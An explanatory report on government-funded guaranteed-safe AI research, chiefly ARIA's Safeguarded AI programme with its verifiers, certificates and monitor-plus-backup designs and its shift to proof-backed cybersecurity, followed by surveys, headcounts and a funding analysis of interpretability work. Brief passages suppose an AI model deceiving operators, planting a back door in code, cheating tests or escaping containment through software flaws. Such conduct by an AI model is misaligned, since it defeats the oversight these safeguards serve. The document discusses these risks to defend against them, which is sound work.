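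## What have governments funded under the name of guaranteed-safe AI?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. It started in 2024 with a plan to place powerful AI behind a checking system called a gatekeeper. Since late 2025 it has concentrated on tools that help AI systems produce software and other artefacts with proofs attached, beginning with cybersecurity. Explaining how large neural networks work was never one of its main aims.

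### How a guarantee can do without an explanation

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes a family of designs that share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of an AI system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and gives a quantitative guarantee if it does.

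For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the world model would cover the power stations, the cables and the possible levels of demand. The specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. The verifier would check the system's plan against both.

An interpretability researcher would want to know what computation inside the network produced the plan, but the verifier only has to establish that the plan is safe. The guarantee is therefore just as good when nobody understands the network. But it covers only what the verifier checked, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the same network would do in another job or find out whether it is trying to deceive its operators.

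The design relies on answers often being much easier to check than to find. For example, it can be very hard to find two whole numbers that multiply to give a particular 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out ARIA's original plan, calls evidence that can be checked in this way a certificate. Under the plan, powerful AI systems would search for certificates, and a program simple enough for people to verify by hand would check them.

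### A program with a proof attached

Nora Ammann, who became the programme's director in 2026, gives a real example in her open letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. The team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in virtually every computer. The AI had no special training in proving theorems. The team proved that

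decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

No amount of testing could cover every file. To see how a proof can, take a much simpler compressor that replaces each run of repeated letters with the letter and the length of the run, so that AAAB becomes A3 B1. The proof has two steps:

1. An empty file compresses to nothing, which decompresses to an empty file.
2. Suppose the method works for some file s, and put one more letter in front of s. If the letter matches the first letter of s, the compressor adds one to the first count. Otherwise it starts a new run of length one. Either way, decompressing gives the new letter followed by s.

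You can build any file by adding letters to an empty one, so the method works for every file. Lean's checker goes through steps like these mechanically. It gives the same result whether a mathematician, a language model or a random text generator wrote the proof. To get a false proof accepted, a model would have to exploit a mistake in the checker or in its basic assumptions.

The guarantee covers only what the equation states. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it without saving any space. The equation also doesn't cover corrupted files that no compressor produced, which an attacker might send. Programmers can prove further properties to deal with both problems, but someone has to think of those properties first.

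### When the system contains a neural network

Some of the systems in ARIA's plan are harder to separate from the network, because the network acts continuously, for example by adjusting the flow of power on a grid. One kind of certificate that Dalrymple lists for such cases is a supermartingale, which works like a danger score. Each possible state of the system gets a score of zero or more, chosen so that

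- the score at the start is at most 0.001;
- the score in every harmful state is at least 1;
- from any safe state, the average score after the network's next action is no higher than the current score.

The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then at most one in a thousand. Across many runs of the system, each stopped if it reaches a harmful state, the average score can't rise above 0.001. Harmful states score at least 1, so if more than one run in a thousand reached one, those runs alone would push the average above that limit.

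A second neural network can learn a suitable score, but the verifier still has to check the third condition for every state, which means calculating limits on what the first network might do. Like a compact proof, this calculation can use the network's weights, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what each part of the network does. The calculation may be feasible for a small controller with a few inputs, but a language model is far larger.

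Engineers can also put a monitor between the network and the grid, and add a simpler backup controller that takes over if the monitor can't verify that the network's next action is safe. The proof then covers the combined system and needs no assumptions about the network.

### The plan in 2024

Dalrymple published the first version of his plan in February 2024. He argued that developers couldn't rely on testing or attacks by skilled users, because people combine models with other software in far more ways than anyone can try. He wanted a gatekeeper that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. Leading AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, search for proofs, and train new networks that were easier to verify.

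He expected three objections, and gave each part of the programme the job of answering one of them.

| Part of the programme | Objection | Planned demonstration | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A modelling language and proof checker that experts in other fields can use | Larger, and renamed Tooling |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system would cost too much to compete | A certified controller that does better in simulation than uncertified ones | Cancelled |
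| Applications | Nobody would use such a system | A real deployment in an important industry | Redirected to cybersecurity |

These demonstrations had a partly political aim. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theory model in which rival countries and companies choose whether to confine superhuman AI to systems with safety guarantees until the danger has passed. They can rationally agree to this if the restriction lasts less than 15 years and still earns them more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth. He guessed that people then expected it to last 30 years and earn 3%, and he hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These figures are all assumptions or guesses, but they explain why he placed so much value on a demonstration on one power grid.

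Dalrymple soon relaxed his standard of proof. In a revised plan, he also accepted estimates that approach the right answer as computation grows, provided the method includes a search for bad cases. Such an estimate may have no firm limit on its error at any given point in the computation. ARC had made a similar concession when it turned from proofs to heuristic arguments, though ARIA's estimates, unlike ARC's, don't have to depend on an explanation of the network.

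ARIA began by funding theory. The web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme listed 22 theory projects in August 2026. Most concern mathematical languages for describing uncertain systems and what they are supposed to do. A few deal more directly with neural networks, including one on faster calculations for verifying them and another on a logic for verified machine learning. Seven of the 22 had closed by then, including the one on faster calculations and Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory, though they may have finished on schedule.

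ARIA expected to pay £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software that would put the theory into practice, according to a notice for applicants, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine more teams started work on possible applications in 2025. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

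### The award that ARIA stopped

The largest single award was supposed to be £18 million for machine learning, almost a third of the programme's budget. ARIA published the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in June. One British non-profit would do all the work, from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. For-profit companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit, because ARIA doubted that they could meet its standards of governance and security. Applicants had to write 30 to 50 pages and find at least £3.6 million from other funders. ARIA had already offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing their proposals.

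The deadline was 1 October 2025. Judging by Dalrymple's account, ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before then. It explained its reasons on 28 November in an interview with him, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. Many of the skills the new organization would have developed now seemed likely to appear in ordinary AI models soon. He told two colleagues that he would more likely than not pick no winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

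Dalrymple's reasoning is convincing for skills such as writing proofs and turning a scientific paper into a mathematical model. AI companies want their models to be good at mathematics and programming anyway, and £18 million is very little compared with what they spend. His reasoning is less convincing for another part of the cancelled work, training networks that are easy to verify. A model can be excellent at finding proofs without making other networks easier to verify, and AI companies have less commercial reason to develop such networks. The interview doesn't discuss this part separately.

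ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling. Dalrymple wanted the tools to verify more than control systems for physical equipment, such as software and computer chips. ARIA would release the tools as open source, and AI companies could use them to train models. A programming model can pass a few tests by cheating, but cheating is much harder when the score depends on a proof covering every case. Models trained this way would also be better at using the tools.

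### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as power grids and supply chains, though it let existing projects run to completion. It had wanted to offer a safer way of using advanced AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This would greatly reduce the danger only if people couldn't easily get the most dangerous AI elsewhere, and ARIA concluded that rapid progress had disproved that assumption. For example, a gatekeeper on the national grid can stop the grid's own AI from causing a blackout, but not an attacker who uses a different model.

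Dalrymple then chose to become a technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. ARIA said that the change didn't affect the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. It still listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026. By 23 November she was no longer on the programme's team list, and ARIA gave no reason on the page.

The revised plan came out in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says the direction changed because AI had progressed unexpectedly fast and countries had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. She therefore wants to make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, which individual organizations can start to do without a treaty. The programme ends in 2027, which left little time to wait for an agreement.

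Cybersecurity seemed urgent because AI had become very good at finding software flaws. The funding call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), cites a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws, but an attacker may need only one important flaw that they missed. A proof could rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

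Engineers have known for years that this can work. From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called HACMS that produced verified flight software, including software for a helicopter with people on board. Expert attackers couldn't break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. She took over after ARIA stopped the machine-learning award, so her arrival doesn't explain that decision.

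The obstacle has been the amount of work required. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. In one large test, researchers gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the proof language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These results are encouraging, but someone had already written the specifications, and a complete operating system is much harder to verify than a single benchmark task.

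ARIA offered £20 million in the call. It planned to give each of three to six teams between £2.5 million and £3.5 million to build secure software, and to pay a separate team to attack it. Work would proceed in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, the builders write a component and prove that it meets its specification.
2. For one week, the attackers try to break it. They can see how the builders worked.
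3. In the last week, the builders study any successful attacks and choose the next target.

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with a total of £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android phones. ARIA has kept the call open to more builders. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October as that autumn's deadline, and by December ARIA planned to review further applications every quarter.

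The £18 million moved to tooling, the £14.2 million planned for software and interfaces and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £54.2 million, nearly the whole budget. That would leave less than £5 million for the theory projects, the nine earlier application teams and everything else. Some of these figures were plans, and ARIA may have spent less, so the exact division is unknown, but tooling and cybersecurity clearly take up most of the money.

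### What the change means for interpretability

ARIA's decision to stop the machine-learning award is poor evidence about whether research into the mechanisms of large models can succeed. ARIA had hardly funded that research before the decision, and failed attempts to prove things about neural networks were not the reason it stopped the award. If anything, it has more faith in formal proof than before, because it expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce.

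The change leaves less public money for proofs about networks. The cancelled award covered the programme's work on training verifiable networks, which the dropped applications would have used. Neural networks are still in the plan because Ammann wants the new modelling language to be able to describe them. She considers this more a practical problem than a conceptual one, since a network is mathematically just a continuous function. She is right about describing a network, but her point applies much less to proving something useful about it.

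ARIA now mainly wants proofs about what AI systems produce. If a language model writes a firewall with a hidden back door that violates the specification, the checker will reject the proof, and nobody needs to know why the model put the back door there. But the same model might also give advice, run experiments or negotiate with customers, and a verified firewall is no evidence that it will do those things honestly. ARC's estimates are meant to cover that kind of behaviour. Two of the compact-proofs researchers have moved in the same direction as ARIA by founding a company to verify software.

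The projects on containing AI agents are more closely connected. A provably secure container would reduce developers' need to predict what an agent will try, but it would only stop escapes through software flaws. An agent with permission to send email, for example, can still use it to do harm.

Ammann's plan assumes that AI systems can speed up the programme's work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but she says how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She doesn't claim that the programme can do without other safety research, and one of her open questions is whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

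### Can anyone write an adequate specification?

The objection Dalrymple put first, that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, applies to both versions of the programme. He accepts that people can't write down a single complete model of the world. He wants experts to build a separate model for each task with AI's help, and other people to audit those models.

His modelling language is supposed to allow for two kinds of ignorance. If engineers know how often a component fails, they can use a probability. If they have no basis for a probability, they can give a range, and the guarantee must hold for the worst value in it. For example, if they assume only that demand on a grid will be between 20 and 40 gigawatts, a demand of 45 gigawatts would void the guarantee. A range of 0 to 200 would be safer, but perhaps no controller could meet the specification across all of it. Compact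 proofs have a similar problem.

Dalrymple also restricts the first applications to fields that scientists already understand and where small initial differences don't make the outcome unpredictable. This restriction makes his claim much more plausible for power grids and supply chains, but it excludes many of the situations that worry people most, such as an AI system manipulating its users, for which there is no agreed scientific model.

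Harm is difficult to define even in a well-understood field. Dalrymple suggests limiting the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing. To apply this, engineers need a formal definition of injury and a model of what would have happened without the AI's action. A system could meet the requirement by doing nothing, so engineers would also need to specify how well it must perform.

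A world model may also be wrong in ways that nobody notices beforehand. ARIA proposes comparing the model with incoming data while the system runs, and investigating or switching to the backup if the two disagree. This is sensible, but it helps only if the sensors detect the difference in time and the backup still works in the new conditions.

Software specifications are easier to write, but ARIA admits that they can still be incomplete and that attackers may use a route nobody considered. For example, manufacturers often describe what a processor does in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two engineers can read the same passage differently. The attacking team is meant to expose these problems. If it breaks a verified component, the builders learn that they left something out of the specification or made a false assumption. A failed attack gives them some evidence that the specification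 is good but doesn't prove it.

ARIA also excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a device's physical signals. It cites estimates that the attacks it does include account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Perfect proofs for all the world's software would therefore not prevent most of the total cost, though ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on the excluded attacks.

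Finally, someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. ARIA funds social scientists to study how the people affected could take part in that decision. Ammann expects people's work to shift towards specifications as AI takes over the search for proofs, and part of the tooling budget pays for ways to help them spot hidden assumptions. With good tools, a small team may be able to review a firewall's specification, but it is less clear that anyone could review one for a general-purpose assistant.

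### Other public money

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, is broader than ARIA's programme. Its research agenda includes interpretability and theoretical subjects such as computational complexity and learning theory. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. More than £27 million was then available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Even if the first 60 projects received all of it, the average would be about £450,000, less than a fifth of the minimum ARIA planned to give each team of builders. A second round was due to open that summer.

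The Alignment Project has both public and private backers. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among them, along with ARIA. Adding the project's total to those of its backers would therefore count some money twice. It is unclear how much of the £27 million went to interpretability or theory.

In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The institute is best known for testing the most powerful models before release, so much of the new money may pay for testing, but some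 could go to alignment research.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, a $20 million programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy, to support research on machine-learning systems backed by rigorous evidence of safety. DARPA started AI Quantified in 2024 to find mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can do. Both programmes have goals close to those of rigorous interpretability, but a project in either could succeed without explaining how a network works internally.

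In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attacks, together with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the agency where Christiano worked. The plan set no budget for the programme, and it is unclear how much new money has followed. It also didn't require proofs or numerical estimates, so the agencies could carry out the recommendation in full by funding only pragmatic interpretability.

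## How far can spending and headcount be read as a judgement on the research?

Spending and headcount are very weak evidence of whether people expect proof-grade interpretability to succeed, because a small theory group can receive all the money it can use and still account for less than 1% of the field's budget. Surveys measure opinion more directly. In the most detailed one, respondents rated practical uses of interpretability well above formal verification, but no more than 12 people rated any of the areas closest to rigorous interpretability.

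### What researchers say when asked

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, many of them authors of important papers in those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them.

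Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance rating was how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. The tractability rating was how far they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for promise, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions.

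| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 7–8 |
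| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 7–8 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |

In the survey, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, followed closely by several kinds of tests for dangerous abilities. Applied interpretability also ranked well, while most theoretical areas were in the bottom half. These results fit with the move towards pragmatic interpretability, but the survey closed nine months before Google DeepMind's team announced its own change of direction.

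None of the 105 areas was specifically about mechanistic estimates or heuristic arguments. Formal verification is the nearest match, though it can include proofs that don't require anyone to understand the network. The tractability question also put slow research at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, because it asked about progress with $10 million in two years. They separately list areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance on those terms. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. Christiano has written about this problem, which involves extracting information a model has learned even when its answers are false.

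With so few ratings, one person could change the ranking a lot. Three people rated the importance of understanding language models' reasoning, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have dropped from 12th place to 27th.

The averages also hide sharp disagreements. Respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, followed by feature and circuit analysis. Twelve people rated the importance of verifiable architectures, with an average of 3.92. Because every rating was a whole number, the published average and variance imply that seven or eight of them gave a 5, three or four gave a 1 or 2, and none gave a neutral 3.

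The value of high-risk research often depends on a premise that experts dispute, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to pass it over for subjects nobody dislikes. Another funder could read the same ratings, agree with the seven or eight enthusiasts, and prioritize verifiable architectures.

Other sources of opinion are less specific. *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* reports that interviewees were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outputs, and governance research. Its author warns that the interviews were a loose collection, not a representative survey. The interviewees' enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability may not extend to the version that aims at proof. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on verification, which it defines as assessing whether a system works as specified.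 The section shows that verification has support, but not how much money people would move to it from testing.

### Counting the people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of papers and posts into about 70 research agendas and estimates how many full-time staff work on most of them.

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's approach) | 1–10 |
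| Learning-theoretic alignment (Kosoy's approach) | 3 |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | 10–50 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |

If these ranges are right, there could be anywhere from 10 to 200 people reverse-engineering networks for each person working on heuristic explanations. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. It explains how it collected and sorted the papers, but not how it estimated the staff numbers. The same researcher can appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The review mostly covers work developed enough to write a paper about, which may leave out theorists whose ideas are at an early stage. It doesn't total the funding for each agenda.

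The review covers the year ending in November 2025, just before Google DeepMind's announcement. By these estimates, about three times as many people were doing reverse engineering as pragmatic interpretability. Staff numbers may change well after opinions do, because people have projects to finish and skills that suit their current work.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by employer instead. It finds 604 full-time technical staff at 67 active organizations, including 4 at ARC, 2 at Kosoy's group CoRAL, 8 at Timaeus and 29 at Goodfire. The author estimated each organization's headcount after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and calls these estimates intuitive guesses.

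Counting by employer can mislead when one organization pays for research at another. ARIA has one person in the table, although it funds theorists at universities and elsewhere. The table also puts each organization in only one category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, about a third of that category, even though Anthropic has separate teams for subjects such as AI control. All 30 people at Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, so the interpretability category leaves out its interpretability team.

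The total may also be too low. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the new figures for past years were consistently higher than the old ones, and suggested that the true current number might be 50–100% higher than the count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people.

The two sources do agree about the smallest groups. ARC's four people are within Arb Research's range of one to ten, and ARC's own website listed five full-time researchers a year later. These counts are enough to conclude that very few people work on mechanistic estimates. But the number could be small because the idea is poor, because hardly anyone has the right skills, or because the work can use only a few people at this stage.

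Money and headcount also give different impressions of the field. Goodfire had about seven times as many staff as ARC in the 2025 count, but the gap between the investment Goodfire received and ARC's yearly spending was far larger, though a company may spend that money over several years.

### Two projects with invented figures

A simple example shows how a funder can favour a project and still spend little on it. All the figures are invented.

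| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 60% |
| Benefit if it succeeds | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Expected benefit | 1 unit | 0.6 units |
| Most it can use | $5 million | $200 million |
| Expected benefit per $1 million | 0.2 units | 0.003 units |

A funder with $205 million would pay for both projects in full. B would get forty times as much money as A, although A offers about 67 times as much expected benefit per dollar. An outsider who saw only the spending might conclude from A's 2.4% share that the funder had little faith in A.

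The spending shows almost nothing about how likely the funder thinks A is to succeed. A is the better use of a dollar as long as its chance of success is above 0.15%, because at 0.15% its figure is 0.0015 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.003, the same as B's. A funder would spend $5 million on A whether it gave A a 1% chance or a 90% chance.

The amount becomes more informative if A could use more than it gets. Suppose A receives only $2 million while the same funder keeps paying for B. The funder may think A's chance of success is below 0.15%, expect a smaller benefit, or have a practical reason for holding back. An outsider can't infer what a funder believes from a real grant without knowing how much more the group could have used, and totals for the field don't include that figure.

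The example favors A by assuming that its success would be worth ten times as much as B's. If A's benefit were only 0.1 units, B would be the better use of money even at A's 10% odds. People who disagree about rigorous interpretability may disagree about the benefit as well as the odds, and a spending total can't separate the two.

### What else decides where the money goes

Theory groups often can't use much money because few people are suited to the work. O'Brien and colleagues name a shortage of researchers with the technical skills as one of the main limits on the whole field. A larger budget wouldn't quickly produce more people suited to ARC's mathematics. Coefficient Giving funded Tsimerman's institute quickly, which suggests that in this case the funder had been short of founders rather than money.

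However, a shortage of researchers can partly reflect doubts about the research. Some mathematicians may stay away because they have looked at the problem and think it hopeless, while others have never heard of it, and both groups affect the headcount in the same way.

Investors also have reason to avoid theory because they need to earn a return. If a proof method made every company's models safer, most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't paid for it. In the example, an investor who couldn't charge anyone for A's benefit would put nothing into A, even if it had a 90% chance of success. Goodfire's funding therefore shows that investors expect customers for partial explanations, but it doesn't show what they think of complete ones.

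Funders may also agree about the mathematics but disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Suppose A needs five years, and a funder thinks there is a 70% chance that powerful AI will arrive before then and make the work useless. A's chance of helping falls from 10% to 3%, even though the funder's view of the mathematics hasn't changed. A is still 20 times as good as B per dollar, but its advantage has shrunk by more than two-thirds.

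Good proposals are also difficult to recognize, as Open Philanthropy admitted in its 2025 call. Suppose only one proposal in ten is as good as A, the rest are worthless, and the funder can't tell them apart. A randomly chosen proposal then has a 0.3% chance of succeeding in time, which is a tenth of A's 3% and only twice the 0.15% at which B becomes the better choice. Together, the shorter deadline and the inability to judge proposals have reduced A's advantage from a factor of 67 to a factor of two, without any change in the funder's opinion of a good proposal.

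Some of the people who allocate money and staff have interests of their own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can have an incentive to understate what their models can do in order to meet regulations, and so may spend too little on finding hidden abilities. A reliable estimate of how often a model would fail catastrophically could be just as inconvenient for a company about to release it. A company might also invest heavily to help its reputation, so self-interest could raise spending as well as lower it.

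The direct evidence has similar problems. Respondents rated subjects close to their own, and the survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research. If they did, the low tractability score for formal verification is stronger evidence against it. But the categories were broad, and some of the 11 people who rated formal verification may have been experts in a neighbouring subject. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's review. There is no sign that this affected the staff estimates, but a review like this can influence where newcomers and smaller funders look next.

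Finally, funders and researchers copy one another. O'Brien and colleagues worry that without better guidance, people will put resources into the most visible organizations and the prevailing methods, crowding out more useful work that gets less publicity. They cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1968 that well-known scientists get a disproportionate share of the credit for discoveries. Sparse autoencoders may be a recent example of such copying, since Google DeepMind's team concluded that researchers had probably over-invested in them.

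Grants from several funders are weaker evidence of a project's quality if the funders copied each other. If one funder studies a proposal carefully and four others follow its lead, the five grants reflect only one independent judgement. Funders can also share donors. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, gets part of its initial money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already finance the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. It may still reach different decisions, because different people evaluate its applications.

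Theory can also gain funding when donors copy each other. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution may persuade other donors that rigorous alignment research is respectable, even if they have learned nothing new about its chances of success.

### Events that reveal more than totals

An event is good evidence of a belief if it would be much less likely without that belief. Kaur applied the same reasoning to clean test runs.

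Suppose, again with invented figures, that an outsider gives a 50% chance that funders consider a theoretical approach hopeless, then learns that it receives less than 1% of the field's money. If the chance of such a small share is 99% when funders think the approach hopeless and 95% when they think it promising, the outsider's estimate should rise only to 51%. Now suppose instead that a funder cancels a call for proposals and explains that every attempt so far has failed for the same technical reason. If the chance of that is 40% when funders think the approach hopeless and 5% when they think it promising, the estimate should rise from 50% to 89%.

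A cancellation is ambiguous without an explanation. If ARIA hadn't published its reasons for cancelling an award, an outsider could easily have concluded that it had lost faith in proofs.

Published reasons can still mislead, because an organization chooses which ones to give and may leave out a disagreement among its staff or a shortage of good applicants. ARIA's explanation was unusually frank, but it does not make clear what ARIA thought of training verifiable networks, the part of the award closest to rigorous interpretability.

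An expert's choice of job can be informative because it means giving up other options. Christiano could probably have worked almost anywhere in AI safety, and he chose ARC despite an estimated chance of success of about one in ten. This suggests that he means what he says about the value of success. It is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the person who decides to lead a project is likely to be among the most optimistic of those qualified. If 20 experts considered the job and 19 thought the project hopeless, the public would probably hear only from the one who took it. Christiano also founded ARC, which may have made him more willing to return.

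Departures, such as those from ARC or Gross and Agrawal's move to software verification, are harder to interpret. Researchers may leave because they have become pessimistic about the work, but they also leave for better pay, a different city or a problem they can solve sooner.

A change of plan after a failed prediction is stronger evidence. For example, Google DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders after an experiment contradicted its researchers' prediction. They had worked on sparse autoencoders for more than a year, so the result counted against their own work. But the experiment tested only one tool on one kind of task, and it did not involve proofs about networks.

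If a funder refused to renew a grant and explained why, the refusal would be especially useful evidence of what the funder thought about giving the same group more money. Outsiders rarely have this evidence because published lists of grants include only successful applications.
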